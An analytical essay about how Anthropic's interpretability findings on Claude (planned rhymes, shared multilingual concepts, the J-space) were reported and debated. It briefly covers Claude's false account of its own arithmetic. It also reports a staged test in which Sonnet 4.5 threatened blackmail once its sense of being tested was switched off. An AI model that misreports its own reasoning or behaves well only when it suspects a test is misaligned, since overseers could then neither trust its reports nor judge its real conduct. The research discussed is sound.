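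Saying that a neural network has a language of thought is a big philosophical claim. Anthropic's post doesn't mention Fodor, and its writers may have meant the phrase only as a vivid name for concepts that several languages share. Shared concepts would give Claude something like a common vocabulary, but a language also needs a grammar. The overlap score can't detect a grammar, because it counts the features that are active anywhere in a paragraph without measuring how they fit together. In principle, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" could get a perfect overlap score.

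The swaps are closer to what Fodor had in mind. Claude can apply "opposite" to "small" or "hot", and "synonym" to "small", so it combines an operation with an operand in an orderly way. But these combinations are very simple, with one operation and one word each. A test of Fodor's idea would need thoughts in which order matters, and it would have to show that Claude uses the same features in every language to keep track of who did what to whom.

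Others repeated the idea of a "universal language of thought" with fewer hedges. Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude "in a sense" translates concepts into a common mental language. The Decoder kept "appears" but presented "universal language of thought" as the researchers' own name for their finding. IBM quoted an expert, El Maghraoui, as saying that "there's a shared abstract space where meanings exist" and that IBM's models show similar patterns. Most of that quoted phrase is in Anthropic's post word for word, and IBM's article gives no data on its models, so the article offers little independent confirmation.

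*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the phrase in almost the opposite sense, to mean the human language in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The researchers choose that language by writing the first few words of the reasoning in it.

### Later tests in other models

Lindsey and colleagues ended by asking whether a model would still have a default language if its training drew more evenly on different languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, using the same kind of replacement model. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up from 90 per cent of the text down to an equal fifth. They measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread across the languages.

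In Harrasse and colleagues' 12-layer models, the features in the middle layers were the most multilingual, whatever the mixture of training languages. The same was true of a model that had seen no English, so shared concepts don't depend on a dominant language. The pattern was missing from their 4-layer models, which gives some support to the idea that model size matters. Even the models trained on equal amounts of each language did better in English, which Harrasse and colleagues put down partly to the way the software splits words into tokens.

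Which language has the advantage seems to depend largely on the training data. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* describes earlier work in which models built for Japanese defaulted to Japanese instead of English. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined an audio model by decoding its middle layers into words. When the recordings and prompts were in English, 52.6 per cent of the leading words were English and 38.5 per cent were Chinese. Evidence like this fits the view that models think in concepts, with a bias toward certain languages, much better than the view that they think in English.

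Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, questioned whether the middle layers are language-neutral. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and calculated an average internal state for each language in Llama 3.2 1B. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98 per cent of sentences had internal states closer to their own language's average than to the others. In another test on over 200 languages, they could identify the language throughout the model.

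Harrasse and colleagues had studied the same Llama model and found the usual shared multilingual representations in its middle layers. The two results are compatible, because a model that has to answer in French must represent the fact that the text is French, and Claude's graphs show such a representation alongside the shared concepts. The test by Martins and Dunn may also favour language over content, because it averaged over all the words of a sentence, and the language stays the same from word to word while the meaning changes. Their paper is a good reason to avoid the word "non-linguistic", but it doesn't show that the shared concepts are missing.

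A model's language features may partly reflect the script a text is written in. According to *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), researchers found that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual non-Latin script activates a largely different set of language features. However, models rarely see such text, so its unfamiliarity may explain some of the difference.

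Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested the order in which a model settles the language and the content of an answer. They chose passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. Then they copied the internal state at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying from a translation into English at around layer 16 switched most of the outputs to English. This happened whether the copied state came from the same passage or an unrelated one, so at that depth it carried a language and no content. Content began to carry over at layer 17, and a specific language other than English was settled only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order. This is good support for the claim that English has a head start, and the method doesn't need a replacement model.

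### Languages with little training data

Anthropic wrote in its post that the shared space suggests Claude can learn something in one language and use it in another. Perrigo saw hope in this for speakers of "low-resource" languages, which have little online text for models to learn from. If a model already has the concepts, it might need only enough text in a new language to connect the words to them.

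Later evidence suggests that the connection is the hard part. *Bridging the Language Gap*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, starts from the observation that a model can answer a multi-step question in English and fail the same question in another language. The Dallas question also takes several steps. So shared concepts don't guarantee that a model can use a fact in every language it handles.

Harrasse and colleagues looked for the cause by training their models further on Arabic, Chinese and German and checking which features changed. The biggest changes were in the late layers, where the model turns shared concepts into words of a particular language. Arabic had an additional problem in the first layers, which have to reassemble words because the software often cuts them into small fragments. Both problems lie outside the shared middle layers that reporters wrote about.

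Qian and Scherrer took reading questions that a model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and copied the internal state from the successful run into the failed one. Accuracy was 22 per cent when they copied the state at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17, while states from unrelated questions left the model at about chance. However, the questions were multiple choice, so the copied state may have contained little more than the letter of the right option. The same kind of copying only slightly improved translation into a single target language, where a letter is no help.

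*When Meanings Meet* (2026) supports Perrigo's hope more directly. Researchers followed models through training and found that shared concepts appear early and then stay fairly stable, so later training can focus on connecting more languages to them. A relatively small amount of high-quality text aligned across several languages improved the connection more than text that paired each language only with English. The connection also depended on how similar a language was to others and on the mix of training data, so an isolated language with little text would probably gain least.

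Perrigo's warning about English also has some support, at least for grammar. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) summarises studies in which models tended towards English-like constructions when writing other languages, and made errors influenced by English even in languages with plenty of training text. Feature overlap can't show whether models also carry over the assumptions of English-speaking cultures, which was Perrigo's larger concern.

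## Headlines, brain metaphors and the charge of overclaiming

"Language of thought" was one of many phrases about minds and brains in the March 2025 announcement and the news reports on it. The boldest were in titles, which many people see without reading further. Anthropic wrote in its title that it was "tracing the thoughts" of its model, and VentureBeat wrote in its headline that the model "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies".

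### What the images suggest and what the method does

Readers of Anthropic's title would probably think the company can follow what goes through Claude's mind as it answers, perhaps in any conversation. The researchers had traced how features influence one another in an imitation of Claude, on single short prompts, and spent hours interpreting each result. The titles of their two papers refer to circuits, computational graphs and biology, and do not use the word "thoughts".

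Researchers study the replacement model and have to check what they find by experimenting on Claude, but Anthropic's other main image, the "microscope", suggests that they look at Claude itself. IBM took the image further, with a picture of scientists at a microscope and an opening paragraph in which researchers are "watching these processes unfold in real time", although they work out each graph long after the model has answered.

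VentureBeat's headline was stronger than its article, which doesn't use the headline's words "secretly" or "lies". VentureBeat reported that Claude picks possible rhymes before it begins a line and sometimes claims to have done a calculation that its internal activity doesn't reflect. "Secretly" suggests that Claude was hiding its plan, but users can't see anything a model computes before it writes a word, including how it works out the grammar. For the invented calculation, the article quoted the researchers' term "bullshitting", which they took from Harry Frankfurt, who defined it by contrast with lying.

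PC Gamer's "brain scanner" seems to have come from MIT Technology Review, which wrote that Anthropic took inspiration from "brain-scan techniques". The Slashdot user tomatoguy copied out the passage in *Anthropic can now track the bizarre inner workings*. PC Gamer, which worked from the magazine's article, repeated the claim and put the scanner in its headline, though in the text it wrote only that the tool is "a little like" one. Anthropic's post doesn't mention scans. It compares the couplet experiment to the way neuroscientists alter activity in parts of the brain, for example with electrical or magnetic currents.

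The switch to a brain-scan comparison left out the best part of the evidence. A scan shows which parts of a brain are active during a task, but not whether that activity causes the behaviour. Anthropic's researchers changed the activity inside the model and saw its behaviour change.

Kahn's comparison in Fortune with fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, has the same weakness. It also makes the tool seem more direct than it is, because an fMRI scanner records the subject's own brain. Kahn explained later in the article that the researchers had trained a separate model, so readers who got that far could correct the impression.

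In TIME, Perrigo's phrase "perfect HD" suggests that researchers can replay a sharp recording of Claude's thinking, but that is true only of the raw numbers. His article has a cautious title, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, and makes its bold claim in the text. The reverse is true of VentureBeat's article.

TechSpot's phrase "like following the wiring in a brain" is closer to what an attribution graph shows, though the site also wrote that Anthropic used the technique to "spy on" Claude. Emmanuel Ameisen, the first-named author of the methods paper, described the problem more accurately than any of these images when he told IBM that "the box is confusing rather than truly closed". Anthropic could always read every number inside Claude, but working out what the numbers mean is difficult.

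### Where the quotation marks went

Anthropic's post only sometimes put "thinking" in quotation marks, a common way to warn readers not to take a word literally. The detailed account of the couplet says that Claude 'began "thinking" of potential on-topic words'. In the summary near the top, which reporters drew on heavily, Anthropic described the same finding by writing that "it thinks of possible rhyming words in advance", so only people who read as far as the poem saw the warning.

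| Writer | Words in quotation marks | Similar words without them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "in its head", "thinking", "microscope" | "thoughts" (in the title), "thinks", "recognized" |
| Kahn | "think", "reason", "self-reflection" | "lying", "alien LLM brains" |
| Perrigo | "think", "thinking", "microscope" | "planning ahead", "synthetic brains" |
| PC Gamer | "brain scanner" | "AI beings" |
| Waters | "microscope", "thinks" | "LLM Thought" (in the headline) |

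Waters' headline for Campus Technology is the oddest case, because it has quotation marks around "Microscope" but not around "LLM Thought". Readers were probably more likely to believe that the model has thoughts than to imagine an actual microscope. His second sentence does use quotation marks when it refers to what emerges when AI "thinks".

### The charge against Anthropic

The case against the company is that it invited the exaggerated readings. It put "thoughts" in the title of a post for general readers. It also used verbs such as "thinks", "plans" and "recognized" as if they were plain fact, writing for example that the model "recognized it had been asked for dangerous information". All the researchers worked for Anthropic, which published the papers without outside review. The company also sells the model, and its post said that research like this lets people check whether AI is "worthy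 of our trust".

In *On the puzzling behavior of generative AIs* (2025), the Belgian anthropologist Paul Jorion called the case studies "rich, rigorous" but wrote that the researchers "lapse into anthropomorphism". He argued that concepts are shared across languages because it is efficient for a model trained on multilingual text prediction to store similar meanings together, and that there is "no hidden Esperanto or mentalese inside Claude". This is a reasonable objection to the phrase "language of thought", and it is compatible with everything the researchers measured.

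Jorion's alternative explanations are weaker. He suggests that Claude generates candidate continuations, scores them for rhyme and sense, and selects the best sequence. But Claude wrote the rabbit line by taking the most likely token at each step, and the researchers changed its ending by altering features at the line break. He also rejects Anthropic's account of hallucination, in which Claude declines to answer by default and makes things up when that default is wrongly switched off. Anthropic had tested this by activating the "known answer" features, after which Claude quite consistently claimed that Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays chess. Jorion says that his text synthesises a discussion he had with ChatGPT, so part of his warning against seeing minds in chatbots may have come from ChatGPT.

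### The defence

Both papers state their limits at length, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating how ready their methods are for safety audits. The most striking claims also rest on interventions in Claude itself. Anthropic wrote that, in the case of the couplet, the researchers "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". This gives some reason to doubt that they saw only what they wanted to see.

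Chris Olah offered another defence when he told Perrigo that people "don't really have productive language for talking about these problems". He thinks they should ask about mechanisms. This defence has some merit, because "Claude plans its rhymes" is much easier to read than a sentence about features that are active at a line break and affect later tokens, and there is no neutral verb that most people would understand.

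But Anthropic also used more neutral language. In the same post, it described Claude "activating features" for the fact that Dallas is in Texas. In *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet, the company put "thinking" in quotation marks and wrote that it can work out what models are "thinking" only "to some limited degree". Joshua Batson told VentureBeat that the research turns "almost philosophical questions", such as whether models think, into concrete scientific ones. If so, the post's title should not have assumed that they do.

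Anthropic and the outlets overclaimed about different things. Anthropic chose the word "thoughts", stated without qualification that Claude "will plan", and extended the couplet finding from Claude to "models". Kahn, TechSpot and VentureBeat's headline added most of the suggestion that the model was dishonest, although Anthropic came close with "fake reasoning" and "catch it in the act". TIME and IBM exaggerated how directly and clearly the researchers could see inside the model. The outlets' errors are easier to prove, because anyone can check whether the tool works in real time, while Anthropic's depend on what "think" means. But Anthropic had less excuse, because it knew what its own papers said.

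### The J-space in 2026

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), the research behind its comparison between a space inside Claude and conscious thought. It also published a post for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers included Batson, Ameisen and Jack Lindsey.

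Researchers used a new technique called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word at some later point, averaged over many texts. Applying the lens to a layer of the model produces a list of words. The researchers call the collection of these patterns the J-space. It holds a few dozen concepts at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity.

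Anthropic gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and "spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the most active contents of the J-space left Claude's fluency intact but cut its multi-step reasoning to near zero.

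These results resemble global workspace theory, which describes the brain as mostly specialised unconscious processes. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that other processes can read. Anthropic wrote that the J-space plays a similar role in Claude. It limited the claim to "access consciousness", which means only that a system can report a piece of information, reason with it and use it to guide what it does. Gurnee and colleagues take "no position" on how this relates to subjective experience.

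In the post, Anthropic used mental language more freely than it had in 2025, writing that a word can be "on its mind" and that the J-space shows "what Claude is thinking but not saying". It also returned to the rhyming couplet, stating without qualification that Claude "picks the rhyme word ahead of time". The new method supports the old finding, since swapping the planned word in the J-space changes the whole line, but Anthropic again did not say how often Claude plans. However, it was much clearer than before about what it was not claiming, writing near the top that "none of this tells us whether Claude is conscious in the way people are" and describing several differences from the brain.

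### Headlines about the J-space

Some headlines kept quotation marks around the contested word, as in Tahir's *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI* (2026) and Martindale's *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* (2026). Others left them out, including Heaven's *Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts* (2026) for MIT Technology Review. The Tom's Guide headline, *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'*, opens with a line from Anthropic's own video and continues with the claim that the AI "has created its own brain space". The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) went furthest with *刚刚，Anthropic发现Claude“长出”意识！谷歌DeepMind科学家点赞* (2026), in which Claude has "grown" consciousness, with quotation marks around "grown" but not "consciousness".

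The headline of Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) is as bold as most of these, but the article's second paragraph gives its main caveat, that Anthropic "hasn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything". Most outlets in 2025 left their caveats to the end. Axios also counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the paper, so it isn't surprising that, as Bergmann (2026) reported in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, both people who welcomed the work and people who disliked it often took Anthropic to be claiming that its models are conscious. Ojha, in *Mind the J-Space*, judged the company "careful - mostly" to claim something narrower. In *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, the writer's first reaction to yet another report of reading Claude's thoughts was "Again?"

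### Newport's and Hoel's criticism

In the podcast episode *Does Claude Have Private Thoughts?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport (2026) called the J-space work good research but the publicity for it "disingenuous". He described a language model as a series of layers that annotate the prompt for later layers to use. Given a prompt about the colour of the fourth planet from the sun, the J-lens showed "Mars" and "color", and when the researchers replaced Mars with Earth, the model answered "blue". Newport said specialists had long assumed the models work this way. He added that a University of Illinois professor had pointed out that researchers had been exploring the approach since 2022.

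His most persuasive criticism was of Anthropic's emphasis that the J-space had emerged "on its own". Nobody programs the internal patterns of any trained network, including one that recognises handwriting, so the phrase makes something ordinary sound uncanny. He also suggested, without giving evidence, that Anthropic wants the public to feel uneasy so that people forget to ask how it will make a profit.

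Newport's claim that there was nothing new is too strong. A model could be expected to hold "Mars" as an intermediate step, but it was much less predictable that Claude could call a passage French while continuing it in Spanish. Newport also urged Anthropic's researchers to write "real computer science papers" instead of "glorified press releases". But the introduction and the remarks on consciousness that he read aloud and attributed to the paper come from the company post. Bergmann calls the paper itself, by Gurnee and colleagues, "book-length". Newport judged the research partly by its announcement, as many reporters had the year before.

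The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel criticised the paper itself in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He doubts the paper will ever go through peer review, and he wrote that "the difference between press releases and research is getting thinner and thinner". The paper is also so long that outsiders can't answer all of it before people stop paying attention. He argued that being coy about AI consciousness is good business because it attracts talented staff and encourages customers to become attached to the product.

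Hoel's scientific objection is that the J-lens picks out whatever the model is disposed to report. A theory that identifies consciousness with what a system can report would then be trivial, because no experiment could find one without the other. Gurnee and colleagues exclude the model's last layers, where the J-space mostly matches the next word, and admit that their choice of cutoff was "somewhat post-hoc". The paper's sharpest picture of a workspace, a distinct block of middle layers, comes from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. No such sharp block appeared when someone else applied Anthropic's released code to open models, though Hoel cautions that this was an early result and not an exact replication.

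Hoel's criticism is stronger than Newport's, but it targets the theory more than the measurements. He calls the paper interesting on how models use reportable information, and says the lack of good theories of consciousness is "not entirely Anthropic's fault". His objection would be decisive if the company had offered the J-space as proof that Claude has experiences. It is weaker against the claim about access consciousness, because it mainly shows that the standard for access consciousness is easy to meet.

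Chinese commentary also raised the commercial point. *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026), on the news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), called the framing a practised communication strategy and noted that no benchmark score can refute a claim to an inner life. It also complained that talk of consciousness had overshadowed a more important safety finding. In a staged scenario that tempted Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the J-space contained "fake" and "fictional", and the model behaved well. When the researchers turned those patterns off, it threatened blackmail some of the time. The complaint is a fair criticism of the headlines but a less fair one of Anthropic, which called the result concerning and asked how much of a model's good behaviour in tests depends on its suspecting that it is being tested.

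### The outside commentary

Anthropic had prepared for some of this by publishing commentaries from outside experts along with the paper, which it had not done in 2025. The first contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) is by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory that inspired the research. They call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". In reply to a worry like Hoel's, they say that the researchers selected the J-space only for reportability, and then found that the same patterns also serve reasoning.

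Dehaene and Naccache also had reservations. They wrote that the paper did not establish that Claude has ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace that occurs in people. Anthropic then added an analysis in which an ambiguous prompt leads the J-space to settle quickly on one interpretation. Hoel thinks this shows only that the model commits to an interpretation, as anyone would expect. Dehaene and Naccache found the J-space's capacity of about 25 concepts high compared with the three or four items in human working memory. Later analysis suggested that the 25 concepts amount to about six coherent ideas.

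The published commentaries are better than the private comments on drafts that Anthropic sought in 2025, because readers can see the objections and some of what changed in response. They still aren't independent review, since Anthropic chose the commentators, and Dehaene and Naccache have an interest in evidence that favours their own theory. A third commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, tested the work on another company's model. 智东西 reported that he had reproduced all of the paper's core conclusions, but Anthropic described his work more modestly as "an independent replication of some of our findings".

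### Batson's forecast

In March 2025 Batson told Kahn that researchers would need "another year or two" to understand models' thinking better than people's, so the longer deadline is March 2027. There is no agreed way to measure this, so nobody will be able to score the forecast precisely, but the 2026 research gives some idea of progress.

Batson's reason was that "we can just do all the experiments we want", and that part of his argument is well supported. Researchers can swap one concept for another inside a model and watch its reasoning change, an experiment that Dehaene and Naccache say "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Nanda's replication shows that researchers outside Anthropic can do such work on open models too.

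Even unlimited experiments don't guarantee understanding. Hoel points out that a researcher also has to interpret the result and run controls to rule out other interpretations, and he thinks the controls are the hard part with language models. Sixteen months after the forecast, Anthropic called the J-lens "undoubtedly an imperfect method" that can identify only concepts corresponding to single tokens. The company had found what it considers the centre of Claude's deliberate reasoning, but it wrote that it did not know what determines which concepts enter it.

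Batson's forecast looks too optimistic as a general statement, but he may already be right on narrow questions. For example, researchers can plot one feature's response to every two-digit sum, and no one can do the same for a person doing mental arithmetic.

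## The findings in the debate over whether models understand or reason

When Anthropic published its case studies in March 2025, people had been arguing for years about whether language models understand anything. Those who credit models with understanding pointed to Claude's planned rhymes, the concepts it shares across languages, and its use of Texas as an intermediate step in naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. Sceptics pointed to the way Claude adds numbers and to its false account of how it does so.

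### The two positions in March 2025

The sceptics' best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by the linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They argued that a language model stitches words together according to how words combine in its training text, "without any reference to meaning", and that readers supply the meaning. "Autocomplete" is a cruder version of the same idea. Ingram, who wrote about the March findings in his newsletter, credits the linguist Noam Chomsky with the phrase "super-autocomplete".

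The sceptical position combines two claims that people often confuse. The first, about process, is that a model only recombines pieces of text it has seen, guided by probabilities. The second, about meaning, is that a system trained only on text has no connection to the things the text is about. Researchers can test the first claim by looking inside a model. Looking inside helps much less with the second, because a model could have an orderly mechanism and still lack that connection.

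People who thought models do understand or reason argued partly from what models can do, such as passing professional exams, and partly from what good prediction requires. Somers (2025), in *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, an essay for The New Yorker, draws a version of the second argument from the writer Ted Chiang, a sceptic who had called ChatGPT a blurry copy of the web. Chiang also noted that the best way to compress a file of millions of sums is to write a calculator program, so the tightest compression of a text comes from understanding it. Language models squeeze an enormous amount of text into a much smaller set of numbers, and Somers thinks they may be starting to understand it.

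Both views had substantial support. In a 2022 survey, 51 per cent of AI professionals thought that models could truly understand language given enough data. Some people also took the autocomplete view as a reason to think there was a limit to how dangerous language models could be.

### The findings as evidence against autocomplete

In TIME, Perrigo wrote that Claude's planned rhyme ran against the conventional wisdom "in at least some quarters" that models are sophisticated autocomplete machines. The qualification is fair, since many researchers had never held that view. VentureBeat reported that Claude performs "genuine multi-step reasoning" when it connects Dallas to Austin. A DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, found "signs of unprompted reasoning" in the same work, and IBM wrote that Claude handles complex reasoning in ways that "resemble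 human cognition". Simon Willison was more modest in his note on Anthropic's papers, writing that the similar circuits for three languages hinted at "an intriguing level of generalization".

Ingram publicly argued for the finding, writing that planning "(theoretically at least) suggests a form of reasoning". A reader called quinta answered that a symbolic calculator also solves problems that take people a lot of knowledge, yet we say it computes rather than thinks. Quinta said language models might need their own word and suggested "loquate". Ingram replied that his calculator doesn't plan ahead.

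Ingram's reply is weaker than it looks, because chess programs have looked many moves ahead for decades, and quinta could have said that they compute. Planning distinguishes Claude from a pocket calculator and the simplest autocomplete, but it doesn't show that Claude belongs with people rather than with chess programs. A better answer to quinta is that nobody programmed Claude to plan. It learned to do so while being trained to predict text, which the sceptics had thought wouldn't happen.

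Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made some of the largest claims. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that circuits "show the steps in a model's thinking", using the Dallas question as his example. He wrote that Anthropic could already see "how a model reasons through problems", including how it plans rhymes and shares concepts across languages. A year earlier, he wrote, nobody could trace the thoughts of a neural network, and "today we can". He acknowledged that the researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, out of the millions he expects exist.

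Amodei was arguing for more research on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and he assumed that the process is reasoning. Like the company post, he left out the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". In a January 2026 passage reproduced on Glenn Lockwood's website, he listed rhyming, step-by-step reasoning and reasoning about "theory of mind", meaning what other people think or know, as behaviours for which researchers had mapped circuits.

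Others still cited the 2025 work well after newer methods had appeared. In June 2026, the programmer Jay Hack called the case-study paper a "landmark" in *LLMs are not the black box you were promised*.

### The findings as evidence for tricks

Readers disagreed more about the arithmetic case than about the rhymes. In April 2025 the Hacker News user futureshock wrote that models can "reason over facts contained in the model", and cited the mental arithmetic techniques Claude had discovered in training as an example. Another user, ahamilton454, replied that the paper showed "no internal reasoning for math at all" and that models just "vibe" their way to a solution.

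Both commenters got some details wrong. The "special trick" that futureshock described for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is an ordinary entry in Claude's table of digit pairs. In reply, ahamilton454 complained that the model "triggers the same tokens in randomly unrelated numbers", apparently meaning that the 6-and-9 entry is active in a journal citation and a table of astronomical observations. But in those places the right next token depends on adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This is the best evidence that Claude has a general way of adding, but the commenter took it as a sign that the model responds at random.

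A third user in futureshock's discussion, namaria, attacked the method. As Ameisen and colleagues admit, the replacement model used to study Claude can reproduce its output accurately while computing it differently, so namaria concluded that everything Anthropic reported concerns "nothing but such artifacts". namaria was right that the company post never mentions a replacement model, and that readers had to get through two papers of about a hundred pages each to learn about it. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because swapping the "Texas" features inside Claude itself changed its answer to "Sacramento", which would not have happened if those features existed only in the replacement model. The objection has more force where the researchers had a graph and no experiment, as when the graph showed no calculation of a cosine.

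In the larger Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's post, one commenter noted that the replacement model matched the original model's next token only half of the time, and concluded that its results were "completely by chance", like tossing a coin. But a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so random guesses would almost never match.

The same commenter wrote that "all that's happening" is sampling from token probabilities. That is correct but doesn't explain how the model arrives at the probabilities. Similarly, a chess program may pick the move with the highest score, but that description doesn't show whether it looked one move ahead or twenty.

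On Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, the PC Gamer article drew 167 comments. One commenter advised the others to skip it and read Anthropic's own account. Another copied out the article's passages on addition and next-word prediction, the two findings that most strongly support opposite sides of the debate. Anyone who read only the discussion would have seen them together, without the experiments behind them.

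### What the Texas step shows

Lindsey and colleagues say that Claude answers the Dallas question by reasoning "in its head", meaning while it computes its next token, without writing out any steps. The switch to "Sacramento" is strong evidence against the crudest sceptical account, that the model repeats a stored sentence.

The achievement is still small. A database with one table matching cities to states and another matching states to capitals can answer the same question in the same two steps, and nobody thinks the database understands geography. But a person designs the tables and writes the instruction that joins them, whereas Claude learned the facts, and how to chain them, from predicting text. This counts against the claim about process, because a system that only recombined word sequences would not have needed to form a separate stage for the state.

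The findings support much weaker conclusions about meaning. The "Texas" features respond to text about Texas, and someone who shares Bender's view can say that they are a very sophisticated record of which words go together. A Hacker News commenter made a similar but narrower objection about the couplet, arguing that "concept" is a loaded word and that the researchers had found only the internal representation of a word. The antonym experiment answers the narrower objection, because features for smallness that work in English, French and Chinese can't stand for a word in any one of them. It doesn't answer the broader objection, because a representation that several languages share may still have no link to small objects.

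Whether the Texas step is reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined. If it means reaching an answer through an intermediate conclusion that determines it, Claude reasoned about Dallas. But many people expect someone who can reason to do so reliably, on unfamiliar material and over many steps, and one prompt can't show that. The later test on a Gemma model, which found the middle step in nearly all of 100 similar questions, is better evidence of reliability, but all of those questions had the same simple form. Models have also failed in one language on multi-step questions that they could answer in another.

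The shortcut in the Dallas graph also supports the sceptics a little, since a direct association between "Dallas" and "Austin" is roughly what one would expect from a model that only parrots its training text. If the shortcut and the route through "Texas" are both real, the model both reasons and associates, even in completing one short sentence.

Joshua Batson told VentureBeat that the research had made such questions scientific, but also said that "understanding the representations the model uses doesn't tell us how it uses them". In the Texas case, unusually, the researchers knew both what the representation stood for and how Claude used it.

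### Whether shortcuts rule out reasoning

The sceptical argument from arithmetic seems to be that reasoning means applying a general rule, whereas Claude adds using two shortcuts, an estimate and a table of last digits. On this view, Claude gets sums right without reasoning about numbers.

But people also memorise small sums and round in their heads, so they would fail the same test much of the time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the general point soon after ChatGPT came out, when he tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Claude's use of shortcuts can't settle whether it reasons, though the comparison with people doesn't show that it does.

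A person who doubts an estimate can work out the sum on paper and explain why carrying works. Claude can also write out the schoolbook method, and did so when the researchers asked how it got 95, but those steps had played no part in producing the answer. Researchers would have to test whether a model that writes out the steps before answering relies on them, and whether it notices when they disagree with its first estimate. The three chains of thought that Lindsey and colleagues traced suggest that Claude sometimes relies on the steps it writes and sometimes only appears to.

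It is better to judge a set of shortcuts by how widely it applies. Claude's method of addition handles sums that the model may never have seen, and it works in a journal citation as well as after "calc:". It is therefore more than a stored list of sums, though it is not the program that Chiang imagined either. But the researchers who replaced ordinary digits with arbitrary symbols doubted that leading models had grasped the rules of addition. A child who understands addition could work with new symbols, though slowly. This evidence suggests that Claude has learned something more general than its critics think, but more tied to familiar numbers than futureshock supposed.

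People have drawn too much from Claude's false explanation of how it added 36 and 59. The explanation is a good reason to distrust Claude's account of itself, but it is a poor reason to deny that Claude can add. Being able to do something and being able to say how are separate abilities, in people as in models. Fluent English speakers, for example, say "a big red car" without being able to state the rule for ordering adjectives, and nobody concludes that they don't know English.

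### Three meanings of "understand"

Many of these disputes are hard to settle because the two sides use "understand" in different senses. The word can refer to what a system does, how it does it, or what it is like to be the system.

In the behavioural sense, a system understands something if it answers questions about it correctly and copes with new cases. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text messages, is a behavioural test. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes people who think that language models have passed it and are therefore intelligent, people who think that they have passed it but aren't intelligent, and people who think that they haven't passed it. The first two groups agree that the models have passed, so further conversation with a chatbot wouldn't settle their disagreement.

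The findings in Anthropic's post seemed compelling to a Hacker News user called matthiaspr, who proposed checking them with a behavioural test. The test used an invented verb, "to habogink", meaning to perform the reverse of a thing's usual function. Someone asked Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, what it would mean to habogink a hammer, and it answered in under a second that it means pulling out a nail. Another reader objected that this was far too easy, since the invented word only disguises a request for the opposite of hammering.

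matthiaspr then tried "justice", and the models mostly supplied an opposite such as unfairness, without remarking that the rule hardly fits. When the prompt invited them to decline if the concept was too abstract, they declined. One can read this as a failure to understand, or as the ordinary politeness of someone humouring a silly question. Behaviour alone doesn't decide between them, which is a good argument for looking inside.

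The 2025 findings bear almost entirely on the second sense of understanding, which concerns mechanism. A system understands in this sense if it has internal states that stand for things and combines them in ways that suit the problem. The experiments with opposites and state capitals showed that Claude does some of this, but nobody knows how much of its behaviour works this way.

Somers relies on this sense when he argues that a model can grasp what is going on without any inner life, because most human understanding is unconscious too. He treats the couplet as evidence against the old criticism that a system that writes one token at a time can't plan. He writes that if you "squint a little", the workings of a mind might seem to come into view, but adds that you do have to squint. He tells readers that Anthropic's research hasn't been peer-reviewed and that his employer has invested in the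 company. His account of the couplet is a little too strong. He writes that Claude works backward from the rhyme to compose "the line as a whole", but Lindsey and colleagues showed this only for some lines.

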